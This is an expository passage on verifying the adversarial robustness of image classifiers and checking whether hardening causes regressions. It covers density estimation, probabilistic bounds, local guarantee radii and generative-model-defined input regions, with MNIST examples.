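Other guarantees concern random changes to an input. In *Scalable Quantitative Verification For Deep Neural Networks*, Baluta, Chua and colleagues (2020) estimate the adversarial density, which is the share of points within some distance of an image that the network gets wrong. Their tool needs only the network's outputs, so it works on networks too large for ordinary verifiers. Estimating the density directly to within 0.001 at 99% confidence takes over 55 million samples per image, or more than 1,000 hours on a graphics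 processor for a large network. The tool avoids much of this computation by testing only whether the density is above or below a threshold.

Hardening can lower the density of adversarial examples around an input while also reducing the minimal adversarial distance. Suppose half of all changes within the budget fool the undefended network, and the smallest of these has size 0.02. After hardening, only one change in a billion works, but the smallest that works has size 0.01. Random sampling would show a large improvement, even though an attacker who follows the gradient now needs a change only half as large. *Probabilistic Robustness in Deep Learning* (2025) makes the same distinction between worst-case robustness and the chance of hitting an error at random. Baluta and colleagues found that a distance derived from density correlates strongly with the distances that attacks find, so it may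 help to pick candidate inputs, but it can't prove or rule out a regression.

*Get Global Guarantees* (Mu and Lim, 2025) uses hypothesis tests to bound a model's probability of failure under perturbation over a whole distribution of inputs. The bound describes average robustness to random changes, so it can hide regressions on individual inputs, as an average distance can.

A region-wide proof covers every input in a region without sampling. *Exact Upper and Lower Bounds for the Output Distribution of Neural Networks* (2025) computes guaranteed bounds on the distribution of a network's output when the input varies randomly within a box, but scaling the method to larger networks remains future work. Such proofs can't realistically be extended to the whole input space. As Mangal and colleagues note, nearly every real network would violate a requirement that any two nearby inputs get the same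 label, because inputs on opposite sides of a decision boundary get different labels however close they are.

A small region around a tested image is much easier to cover. Moving an image by r changes its minimal adversarial distance by at most r, as long as the correct label stays the same. Suppose a verifier shows that an image's hardened distance is at least 0.12, and an attack shows that its undefended distance is at most 0.04. For any image within 0.04 of it, the hardened distance is then at least 0.08 and the undefended distance at most 0.08, so none of these images has regressed. In general, the radius of the guarantee is half the gap between the two bounds. For the guarantee to reach from one MNIST test image to its nearest neighbour, the gap would have to be at least 0.66. Bosman and colleagues searched MNIST distances only up to 0.4, because they expected every image to have an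 adversarial example within that distance. A proof for one photograph of a road sign therefore won't normally extend to another photograph of the same sign.

It may be more useful to describe the region by what varies in the scene than by pixel values. In one set of questions from the 2026 competition that Ladner and colleagues describe, a generative model attached to an MNIST classifier produces sheared versions of a digit, and the verifier has to prove that the classifier gets every version in a given range right. Attaching the same generative model to an undefended network and its hardened version would show whether hardening had introduced errors anywhere in that range, without anyone choosing individual images. The proof wouldn't cover sheared digits that the generative model can't produce.
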